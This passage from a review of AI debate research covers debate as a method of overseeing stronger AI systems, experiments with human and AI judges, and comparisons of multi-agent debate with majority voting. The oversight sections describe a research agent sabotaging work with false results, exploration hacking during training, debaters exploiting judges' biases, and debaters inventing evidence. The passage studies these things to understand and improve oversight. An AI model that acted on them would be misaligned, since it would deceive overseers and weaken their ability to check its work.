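The protocol also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments by slightly doubting every part of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover to find a stable argument. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

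Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 steps, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong. Even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, there could always be one wrong step somewhere in the proof, so $\rho$ is 100.

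If Alice and Bob go through $d$ levels of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a score of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$. Against a suitable estimator, any prover can expect at most

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. Apart from that margin, a prover who answers correctly 60% of the time gets at most 60% of the score guaranteed to an honest one. Training that rewards high scores should therefore push the prover towards correct answers.

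How quickly it does so depends on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about $\rho^d$ debates to produce a useful signal, compared with $q^d$ if Bob picks one of $q$ subclaims at random each time. With ten subclaims ($q = 10$), three levels ($d = 3$) and $\rho = 4$, training needs about 64 debates instead of 1,000. For a proof in which every step must hold, $\rho$ equals $q$ and the advantage disappears. The researchers suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and use the new protocol for less formal ones, such as conclusions drawn from many noisy experiments.

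The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so a judge can still get individual debates wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructing it requires the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor $q2^{3q}$, which is more than ten billion for ten subclaims. The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error in a July 2026 revision.

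### What a safety case would still have to assume

Even a perfect protocol would be only part of an argument for trusting an AI system. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe what else a developer would need to make that argument. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe where it is used. Theirs is for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre and sends back something like a research paper.

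The developer would have to show that training had brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game, and that this strategy is to answer correctly. The error rate would then have to stay low after deployment, so Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent while it is deployed. Because the setting would also have to tolerate the remaining errors, they restrict the agent to work in which a few mistakes could not cause a disaster. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements.

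Several parts of this argument are missing, including a way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it could have made. The sketch also assumes that the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, that most relevant questions have stable arguments, and that human judges do not make systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but debaters would learn to exploit a bias that all the judges share.

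Buhl and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. An experienced researcher, for instance, may correctly judge that one experiment is more promising than another but be unable to defend that judgment step by step. Debate would then fail to establish a correct answer even though a debater knew it. They conclude that nobody can currently make a strong argument for safety based on debate, though they hope better techniques will change this.

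### Hiding the text from the judge

Whether people can judge debates well enough for the method to work is an empirical question. Testing it requires debaters who are better than the judge, but in 2018 AI systems were still worse than people at most tasks. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

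"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six chosen by the debaters, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. In these debates, the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could change its claim during the game, accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4%.

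Later experiments replaced the pixels with text. Many used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages such as short stories. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer. Their judges could look at the story briefly, whereas later experiments hid it completely, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

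Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid a story from the judges and let human debaters quote from it. The judges could ask questions, and they gave probabilities for the answers instead of choosing a winner. The judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between strong language models helped both people and weaker models judge answers about a hidden text. Selecting for more persuasive debaters improved the judges' accuracy further.

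These results are encouraging, but a judge who cannot see a text has a different problem from one who lacks expertise. If Alice says that the captain sold the ship and quotes the sentence that says so, the judge can understand that sentence as well as she can. Anyone who could read the whole story could answer the question without a debate. The experiments therefore show that debaters can direct a competent reader to the right evidence, but not that a judge can assess evidence only an expert would understand.

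Irving and colleagues had imagined a much harder case, in which a person who knows no advanced mathematics judges a proof thousands of pages long. One debater says the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1,729. The debaters narrow their dispute to one logical step about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints", and the judge, who doesn't know what those terms mean, has to decide whether the step follows. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and left open whether a real person could judge it reliably.

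Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It sometimes reduced accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters. They suggest that the judges' training may be partly responsible, since developers train language models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates.

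### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test without any hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

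In the experiments with people, 507 participants each judged a single case. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but some of it could have come from people giving up mistaken opinions and guessing between the two statements, which would have raised accuracy to 50%. Another group watched a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

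Judges were more often correct when they were confident. Across the groups that watched a debate on the question they had to answer, 61.3% of the answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A supervisor could therefore accept only confident judgements, but this would leave many questions undecided. When groups voted after the debate, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Further discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

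Most AI judges gained little or nothing from the same kind of debate. The table gives the results for judges given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
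| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title calls these models weaker because they score below the debaters on standard tests, but all of them knew far more on these questions than the human judges did. Carro and colleagues think the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little for a debate to add. Even after a debate, people did worse than any of the first five models did without one. The comparison therefore does not show that people are better judges.

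Gemma-3-4B, a small model, answered correctly in nearly three-quarters of cases before the debate, but did no better than chance after reading both sides, so a supervisor using this model would have been better off ignoring the debate.

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges false beliefs to see whether debate could correct them. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to reason from the assigned belief and to give it up if the arguments were strong enough. A model might keep the false belief because it was following the first instruction.

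Discussion also led some AI judges away from the right answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time when they started with it, and switched to it only 17.7% of the time when they started with a false belief. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 18.7% for giving up the right answer and 25.8% for switching to it. Those panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not come from the models alone.

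Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the judge is behind the debaters, but not too far behind. They cite a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, which found that debate without hidden information helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because a debater who cannot tell them apart cannot help the judge do so. The human results are harder to reconcile with the suggestion that the judge should not be too far behind, since people were probably the furthest behind and still gained. The task was also fairly simple, requiring knowledge of unfamiliar facts but not the long chains of reasoning that an expert in mathematics or engineering might use. No outside expert checked the statements.

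### How accuracy changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of the gap directly. For general ability they used Elo ratings, scores computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons, which they took from a website where people compare the answers of two models. A model rated $\Delta$ points above another should win a comparison with probability

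$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. They then ran debates with many pairings of debaters and judges, and gave each model separate ratings for how well it debated and how well it judged.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but had about the same ratings as debaters. Engels and colleagues had expected this, because extra skill can help the honest debater as much as its lying opponent. Two other sets of questions gave a similar pattern, while on a fourth neither rating changed much with general rating. If the pattern holds for stronger models, they should judge debates more accurately even when the debaters are stronger too.

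The estimated accuracy is much less encouraging when the gap in ability is large. Engels and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results and used them to estimate how often oversight by debate would succeed when the strongest model is 400 points above the first judge. They got 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate allows for intermediate models, each judging the next one up, whenever they would improve the result. The success rate falls towards 50% as the gap grows.

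This extrapolates from simple question sets, and some of the judges could not see the relevant text, so part of the difficulty came from missing information. The debaters were also prompted to debate but not trained to, whereas the 2018 theorem assumes perfect play. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training debaters against each other helps, but its judges also could not read the story they were answering questions about.

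## Does debate find better answers than a vote?

On questions with one right answer, a majority vote has usually done at least as well as multi-agent debate while using much less computation. Debate has done better in some cases, mostly when the agents differed from each other or had reasons that others could check.

### The hope of freeing a model from its first answer

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2024) made an early argument for debate. It argued that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. Liang and colleagues called this problem "degeneration of thought" and proposed having another agent raise objections. In their setup, one agent defends an answer, a "devil" argues against it, and a judge decides.

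Zhang and colleagues tested this method and four other forms of debate on nine sets of questions, using four models. They compared each form with a single agent told to think step by step (chain-of-thought prompting). In 36 comparisons, this method never did significantly better than the single agent, and it did significantly worse in 28. An agent told to object will also object to correct answers. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of competition mathematics problems, the method scored 51.9%, while the same model answering directly scored 71.7%.

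The other four methods beat chain-of-thought prompting in only 6% to 14% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier papers reported better results because they used different questions and weak baselines. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.7% with the kind of debate that Du and colleagues introduced. That is about nine points higher than when it answered directly (65.3%), but six points lower than with chain-of-thought prompting (80.7%).

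A majority vote among step-by-step answers did better still, at 82.1%. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat all five debate methods on five of the seven sets where answers could be counted. One debate method scored 85.6% on a programming test, against 78.1% for step-by-step prompting, but its agents could run their code and see the results.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often each method corrected a wrong answer and how often it changed a right one to a wrong one. The methods that often did the first also often did the second, and the more conservative methods rarely did either.

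### Five agents and seven sets of questions

Voting did better on average in Choi and colleagues' tests, but the results varied widely between sets of questions. Five copies of a model debated for two, three or five rounds. The agents read everyone's answers, read only some neighbours' answers, or worked through a central agent that combined the answers. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B with two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the answers, which was the best form of debate on average.

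| Questions | One agent | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful or harmless text | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
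| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

The vote's lead in the average comes entirely from the arithmetic set. Without it, debate averages 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. The vote's lead was broader with another small model, Llama3.1-8B. It averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the best form of debate, and beat every form of debate on five of the seven sets.

With larger models, the two methods scored nearly the same. Three GPT-4 agents that debated for one round scored within one percentage point of a vote on all four sets that Choi and colleagues tried. These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact scores matter less than the comparison.

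Whether debate beats a vote can even depend on the software that reads the answers. On grade-school mathematics, Choi and colleagues first used the rules from Du and colleagues' work to find the final answer in each response. Debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The old rules had marked many correct answers as wrong, which made debate look better than voting.

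### Why counting answers does not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, $\alpha^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha^{(K)}$, where answer 1 is correct. To respond, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws an answer from that set. On average, the chance of each answer is its share of the tally:

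$$P(y=k) = \frac{\alpha^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha^{(j)}}.$$

After each round, the agent adds one to the tally for every answer it has read, including its own. Let $A$ be the agent's total tally, $p_{t-1}$ its belief in the correct answer, $n$ the number of answers it reads and $c$ the number of those that are correct. Its new belief is

$$p_t = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + c}{A + n}.$$

Each answer is correct with a probability equal to its author's belief. If those beliefs average $p_{t-1}$, the agent should expect to read $n\,p_{t-1}$ correct answers, and so

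$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = \frac{A\,p_{t-1} + n\,p_{t-1}}{A+n} = p_{t-1}.$$

A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Under the model, individual debates can raise or lower agents' accuracy, but there is no reason to expect them to be more accurate after a round than before it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one, so each believes the right answer with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five opening answers will be right. Adding all five to each agent's tally makes it 6 to 4, which leaves the belief at 0.6. Five right answers would raise it to 0.8, and none would lower it to 0.3.

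A vote among the five opening answers is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.6^{\,j}\, 0.4^{\,5-j} \approx 0.68.$$

Voting therefore raises the chance of success by eight percentage points over a single agent, with no discussion. If the agents hold one round of debate and then vote, the chance of success falls slightly, from 68.3% to 66.7%. The agents have all updated on the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together. The chance that all five agree also rises, from 8.8% to 12.3%, so an observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would think the debate had helped.

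### How well the model fits

To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. On most sets of questions, it barely changed. For example, Qwen's accuracy on professional medicine was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds. But on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is worse than the theorem predicts.

The flat results also seem to leave out the most important step, the first exchange between agents. Choi and colleagues label the opening answers as round 0, but this series begins with round 1. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time in separate runs, while the five debaters averaged 54.0% in round 1. If this series follows the numbering in the rest of the paper, most of the loss in accuracy came from the first exchange.

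AI judges show a similar pattern. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reports that debate significantly increased several biases in the first round, with little evidence that they decreased afterwards.

Agents can also improve as they talk. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) had pairs of models exchange feedback once. The individual debaters were more accurate than the same models alone in 19 of 21 settings. Compared with models that reflected on their own answers, they were more accurate in only 9 settings, so a second look at the question may explain much of the gain. When a judge model settled the remaining disagreements, debate did better than self-reflection in 20 settings.

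### What the theorem assumes

The agents in this model count answers but do not weigh reasons. Suppose two agents say 8,633 is prime and a third writes that it equals 89 times 97. A majority vote gives the wrong answer, and an agent that only counts answers would move towards it too. An agent that does the multiplication would side with the minority, and the theorem does not rule this out because it does not model agents that check arguments.

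*Learning from Self-Debate* adds a term for an agent's own critique of what it reads. Accuracy rises on average if that critique favours the truth more than the agent's current belief does, and the paper tries to train agents to critique this way.

The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds if all agents start with the same beliefs and everyone reads everyone. If one agent starts with a tally of 4 to 1 for the right answer and another with 2 to 3, their beliefs in that answer are 0.8 and 0.4. After they read both answers, their expected beliefs are about 0.74 and 0.46, so the weaker agent gains as much as the stronger one loses. Choi and colleagues prove that the group's average belief stays the same provided that all agents have equally large tallies and read each other. Mixing good and bad agents therefore doesn't help if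 they only count each other's answers.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion by assuming that agents learn from the content of each response. In their model, each agent tries to infer the right way to interpret a task. It estimates how likely every response would be under each interpretation, then updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

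Suppose an agent thinks that two interpretations are equally likely and reads three responses. Two of them favour the wrong interpretation, but only weakly, since each would be twice as likely if it were true. The third contains a careful argument that would be 20 times as likely under the right interpretation. The odds in favour of the right interpretation are then

$$\frac{20}{2 \times 2} = 5 \text{ to } 1,$$

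even though a vote would go two to one the other way.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the final answer of a debate is more likely to be right than the result of a vote on the opening answers. At least one opening response must be a "correct seed", meaning that the right interpretation explains it better than any other interpretation does. The right interpretation must also make both the task and a correct answer more likely, and no agent may rule it out in advance. Responses must be independent of each other once the interpretation is fixed.

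That last condition is hard to satisfy in a debate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may violate it by copying each other or sharing strong biases, and later rounds are designed to have agents read each other's answers. Copied answers add no new evidence. The theorem also cannot hold for every question, since no debate can improve on a vote that is certain to be right. Still, unlike the counting model, it allows one good argument to outweigh several bad ones.

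### Debating only when it might help

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) say that the two theorems describe different situations. Debate makes no difference on average among similar agents who treat all answers alike, but it can help when one agent has a good argument and the others recognise it. The researchers therefore designed a system in which one agent answers first and consults others only if the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer suggest it is unsure.

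Their tests on three sets of mathematics problems again favoured voting over ordinary debate. They compared a vote among seven answers with a two-round debate among three agents, using two models on each set. The vote won four of the six comparisons, debate won one, and one was a tie. Debate won with GPT-4.1-mini on the hardest problems, scoring 86.4% against the vote's 84.7%, but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

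The selective system did slightly better than the vote with much less computing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition problems, it scored 87.2% and used 1,100 tokens per problem, while the vote scored 86.4% and used 5,200. The difference in accuracy is only four problems, so the saving in tokens is the more convincing result. The agent's confidence was a useful guide to whether its answer was right. Across two models, answers with at least 0.99 confidence were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for those below 0.5.

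### When the agents share a mistake

Voting depends on the right answer being the most popular. If it is, a large enough vote will almost certainly pick it, even if fewer than half the agents choose it. If a wrong answer is more popular, adding voters makes the vote less likely to be right. For example, when each agent has a 40% chance of being right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, a vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

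Copies of one model are especially likely to share a wrong belief because they learned it from the same data. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024), debates often converge on the majority's opinion even when it reflects a common misconception. An agent that holds the misconception reads several others that agree and takes this as confirmation, so the debate fails for the same reason a vote would.

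This matters for discovery because a new idea usually starts out as a minority view. If one attempt in ten finds the right answer and the other nine give the same wrong one, a majority vote of five attempts will choose the right answer less than 1% of the time. A debate could do much better, but only if agents with the wrong answer can recognise the right one.

Agents in a debate often follow the majority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate erased disagreement among AI judges of computer code. That disagreement would have helped identify which programs needed a closer check. The paper also cites logic-puzzle experiments from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), in which pressure from the majority made agents less likely to correct mistakes independently.

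Sometimes agents defer to each other. In an exchange that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, three agents had to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading the others' answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer. The agents had learned little except that someone disagreed with them.

### Using different models

Models from different developers make different mistakes, so a group of them should be less likely to share a misconception. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama3.1-70B for each agent's turn. In the simplest form of debate, the mix averaged 76.7% accuracy across nine test sets, compared with 74.3% for debate using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama.

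The paper describes the mixed debate's result as a clear improvement, partly because the two models averaged only 72.5% with step-by-step prompting. But that figure averages a strong model with a weaker one. In the paper's results, GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step prompting averages 77.0% over the same nine sets, slightly more than the mixed debate, so someone with access to both models would have done just as well using GPT-4o-mini alone.

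The mixed group did best on questions that one of the models could already answer when debating copies of itself. When both models had failed in those debates, the mixed group usually failed too. Its gains came mostly from choosing between answers that one of the models could already reach, and there was little sign that it found new ones.

### Diverse answers and honest confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve debates between copies of one model. They drew on studies showing that human groups do better when people start with different views and say how sure they are.

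One way to get more variety is to have the model produce ten answers and choose five that include as many distinct ones as possible. This raised the share of Qwen debates with at least one correct opening answer from 79% to 91%, but it also removes information about which answer was most common. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are all different. The right answer would easily win a vote among all ten, but the five selected answers would all be different, and the debaters would have to work out which one is right.

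Zhu and colleagues prove that starting with varied answers cannot hurt, but the proof assumes the point in dispute, that a debate's chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises. In practice, variety usually helped. With Qwen, accuracy on formal logic was 54.8% for a vote and 58.7% for debates that started from varied answers. On the full MMLU set, however, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.4% with a vote to 74.3% with these debates, and Llama's also fell. Across 26,624 ordinary debates for each model, more varied opening answers went with larger gains from debate, but accounted for less than half a percent of the variation between debates.

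The other remedy is for agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. If right answers tend to come with higher scores, and agents give confident answers more weight, then belief in the right answer rises on average. In the example with tallies of 3 and 2, suppose each right answer adds 1 to the tally and each wrong one adds only 0.5. The expected belief in the right answer after one round is 0.66 instead of 0.60. If the agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that the weights are reversed, it falls to 0.54.

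Since language models are often confidently wrong, Zhu and colleagues trained their models to report confidence more accurately and to use each other's confidence scores. Debate after this training beat voting in most tests. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in the training, Qwen scored 33.5% with a vote, 35.0% with debate with confidence, and 36.1% with debate using both remedies. Llama scored 29.0% with a vote and 35.2% with debate with confidence.

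These gains show that the martingale result does not apply to every debate, but they are weaker evidence that the agents need to argue. If confidence tracks accuracy, one could ask agents how confident they are and weight their votes accordingly, without any debate. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with a plain majority vote, which ignores confidence.

Choi and colleagues tried two remedies that needed no training. One kept an agent's answer if it matched the previous majority, and the other made agents adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither reached the 76.9% average of a simple vote. They also tested an ideal rule that used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. This raised the five-round debate's average to 82.9%, because agents had often found right answers during debate and then abandoned them.

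### What the agents are trying to achieve

A debate may also fail because its rules encourage the wrong kind of message. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of instructions. Competitive debaters try to persuade a judge of opposing answers. Consensus-seeking debaters try to agree, as in Du and colleagues' method. Collaborative debaters try to give a judge whatever true information is missing, and concede points the other side got right.

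Their case against competition uses a "cheap talk" game, in which players can send any message without penalty. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same confident speeches whether or not their answers are right. A rational judge will learn to ignore the speeches. Neither debater then gains by changing what they say, so this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium. The judge's error rate is the same as with no debate.

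In consensus-seeking debate, agents may instead drop the points on which they disagree, including one that would have changed the judge's decision. A judge who sees only the remaining points cannot do better than one who sees them all. Chen and colleagues conclude that collaborative debate has the lowest error, followed by consensus-seeking debate and then competitive debate.

This ranking follows partly from scoring competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. Agents who want to agree could also babble, for example by both adopting the first answer anyone gives. In some games, competitive debaters also have an equilibrium in which they provide useful information. The proof shows only that competition does not guarantee a benefit.

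The experiments provide better evidence for collaboration. Two models had to decide whether GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task contained a mistake. The main measure, F2, combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of flagged responses that did contain one, and gives more weight to the first. The table shows averages over ten runs for GPT-4o-mini paired with a model of similar ability and with a weaker one.

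| Method | With Llama3.1-70B | With Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Partner alone | 77.3 | 62.4 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 | 42.9 |

Collaborative debate scored highest of the debate methods in both pairs, but with the weaker partner it scored lower than GPT-4o-mini alone. Consensus-seeking debate scored even lower, between what the two models scored alone, much as the counting model would predict. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger agent often gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement.

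The F2 measure favours methods that flag many responses as mistaken. If half of the responses contained mistakes, a program that flagged every one would score 83. On a more balanced measure, in a single run with Llama, collaborative debate scored 76.3, consensus-seeking debate 76.1 and GPT-4o-mini alone 74.9. The advantage of collaborative over consensus-seeking debate almost disappears, but competitive debate still does much worse, at 60.1.

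Chen and colleagues also gave the alternatives more computing power. Voting levelled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 model calls, and collaborative debate scored higher with fewer calls. This is one of the clearer cases of debate doing better than a vote. But the collaborative method had other advantages, because software checked the agents' quotations against the source and the agents debated only when their opening answers differed. When Chen and colleagues let competitive debaters also skip the cases on which they agreed, those debaters improved but still did worse than the collaborative ones.

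### Do real debaters babble?

The theory predicts that a rational judge will do no worse with useless messages than with none. In the experiments, competitive debate scored far below a single agent, so babbling cannot be the full explanation. The judges must have believed some of the misleading messages. Chen and colleagues found that competitive debaters often invented evidence or made overconfident claims. The score also depended heavily on the judge, rising from 62.1 to 71.0 when Llama replaced GPT-4o-mini as both judge and first debater.

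The debaters also had no real stake in winning, because Chen and colleagues instructed existing models to win, agree or cooperate but did not train them on the outcomes. A model instructed to win may write like a stubborn advocate because it was trained on many examples of such writing, not because it has learned that this is the best strategy. The equilibrium results describe players who maximise their chance of winning, so they may fit trained debaters better.

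Some competitive debates clearly inform the judge. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judge, taking a majority vote over several judgements by GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points and cut its errors by 19%, which implies a rise from about 79% to 83%. A judge who learned nothing would have scored 50%, because there were two possible answers. The same voting did not help when the judge heard from only one adviser, which suggests that one-sided advice misled the judge in the same way each time.

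Those debaters could quote the hidden text, and a true answer usually had better quotations to support it. This breaks the cheap-talk game's assumption that the same messages are available whatever the truth is. Alice can argue confidently for either side of a dispute over whether 8,633 is prime, but if it were prime, she could not give the judge two smaller numbers that multiply to 8,633.

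## Do the gains compound or level off as debate is scaled?

Most of the debates described so far had two to five agents and lasted a few rounds, so they may have been too small to show what debate can achieve. Researchers can scale up a debate by adding rounds, agents or computation per agent. The gains compound if each addition makes later ones more valuable, for example because one agent's discovery gives the others a better starting point, and level off if each addition helps less than the one before. All the experiments below keep the models' weights fixed, so they don't test whether gains build up when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's debates.

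### More rounds

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of debate rounds on two sets of 500 questions. When Llama3.1-8B agents debated competition mathematics, their accuracy fell slightly after the first few rounds. When agents running a vision model debated mathematics problems with pictures, their accuracy showed no lasting improvement either. The martingale theorem predicts flat curves like these for agents that only count each other's answers.

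Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced each other's false assumptions. More rounds are unlikely to help in such cases, because each round adds agreement with the mistake. In another 17, a correct answer came up during the debate but the final step failed to pick it.

Accuracy fell more steadily in *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where agents running Qwen3-8B decided whether a statement follows from articles of Japan's Civil Code. Averaged over teams of two to five agents, accuracy declined as debates grew from one round to five.

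For example, in one debate three agents judged the statement that someone who holds a pledge over land or a building pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three correctly accepted it in the first round. In the second, one agent objected that the legal article contained no exception for contracts, the other two agreed, and the group switched to the wrong answer. The instructions asked agents to criticise earlier answers, so they kept looking for objections even when there were no good ones left.

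Nguyen and colleagues suggest ending a debate as soon as all the agents agree. That would have kept the right answer here, but it would also keep any mistake that all the agents make in the first round, as happened with another article in the same study.

Debates can improve for longer when the agents differ in ability. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) teamed two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model and had them speak in turn. In a pilot with 50 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond, most of the gain came by the fourth round, and further rounds added little.

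This rise may not mean that the group surpassed its best member. The majority decides the final answer, so the stronger agent must convince at least one weaker agent for its answer to win, which can take several rounds. Speaking order still mattered after four rounds. On another set of graduate-level questions, teams averaged 54.0% when the stronger agent spoke first and 49.3% when it spoke last.

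The largest reported gain from a single round comes from Agora-Opt, a system that Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Soliloquy to Agora*. It turns a written planning problem, such as how many cans of each of two paints to buy to keep the cost lowest, into equations that solver software can handle. One team of agents runs on GPT-4o and another on DeepSeek-V3. The teams compare their equations and the solver's results, then revise.

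On one set of complex problems, debate may have added less than two points of accuracy. Accuracy rose from 54.1% with no debate to 79.3% after one round, but stored examples may account for that entire gain. Plain GPT-4o without the rest of the system also scored 54.1%, and the GPT-4o team scored 79.3% before any debate once it could look up solved examples. The full system reached 81.1%. Later rounds had small effects, raising accuracy on a set of industrial problems from 71% after one round to 74% after three, but lowering it on an easier set from 93.4% after two rounds to 92.5% after three.

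Agora-Opt's debates sometimes produced answers that neither team had started with. On a set of especially hard problems, both teams were wrong at first in 34% of cases, and debate found the right answer in nearly a quarter of those. A judge choosing between the two opening answers could not have solved any of these cases. However, Lin and colleagues compared debate with such judges and not with further independent attempts, so a second try might have worked as well as debate.

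### More agents

Adding agents helps more reliably than adding rounds, though not by much. Li and colleagues increased the number of agents in their debates from two to six.

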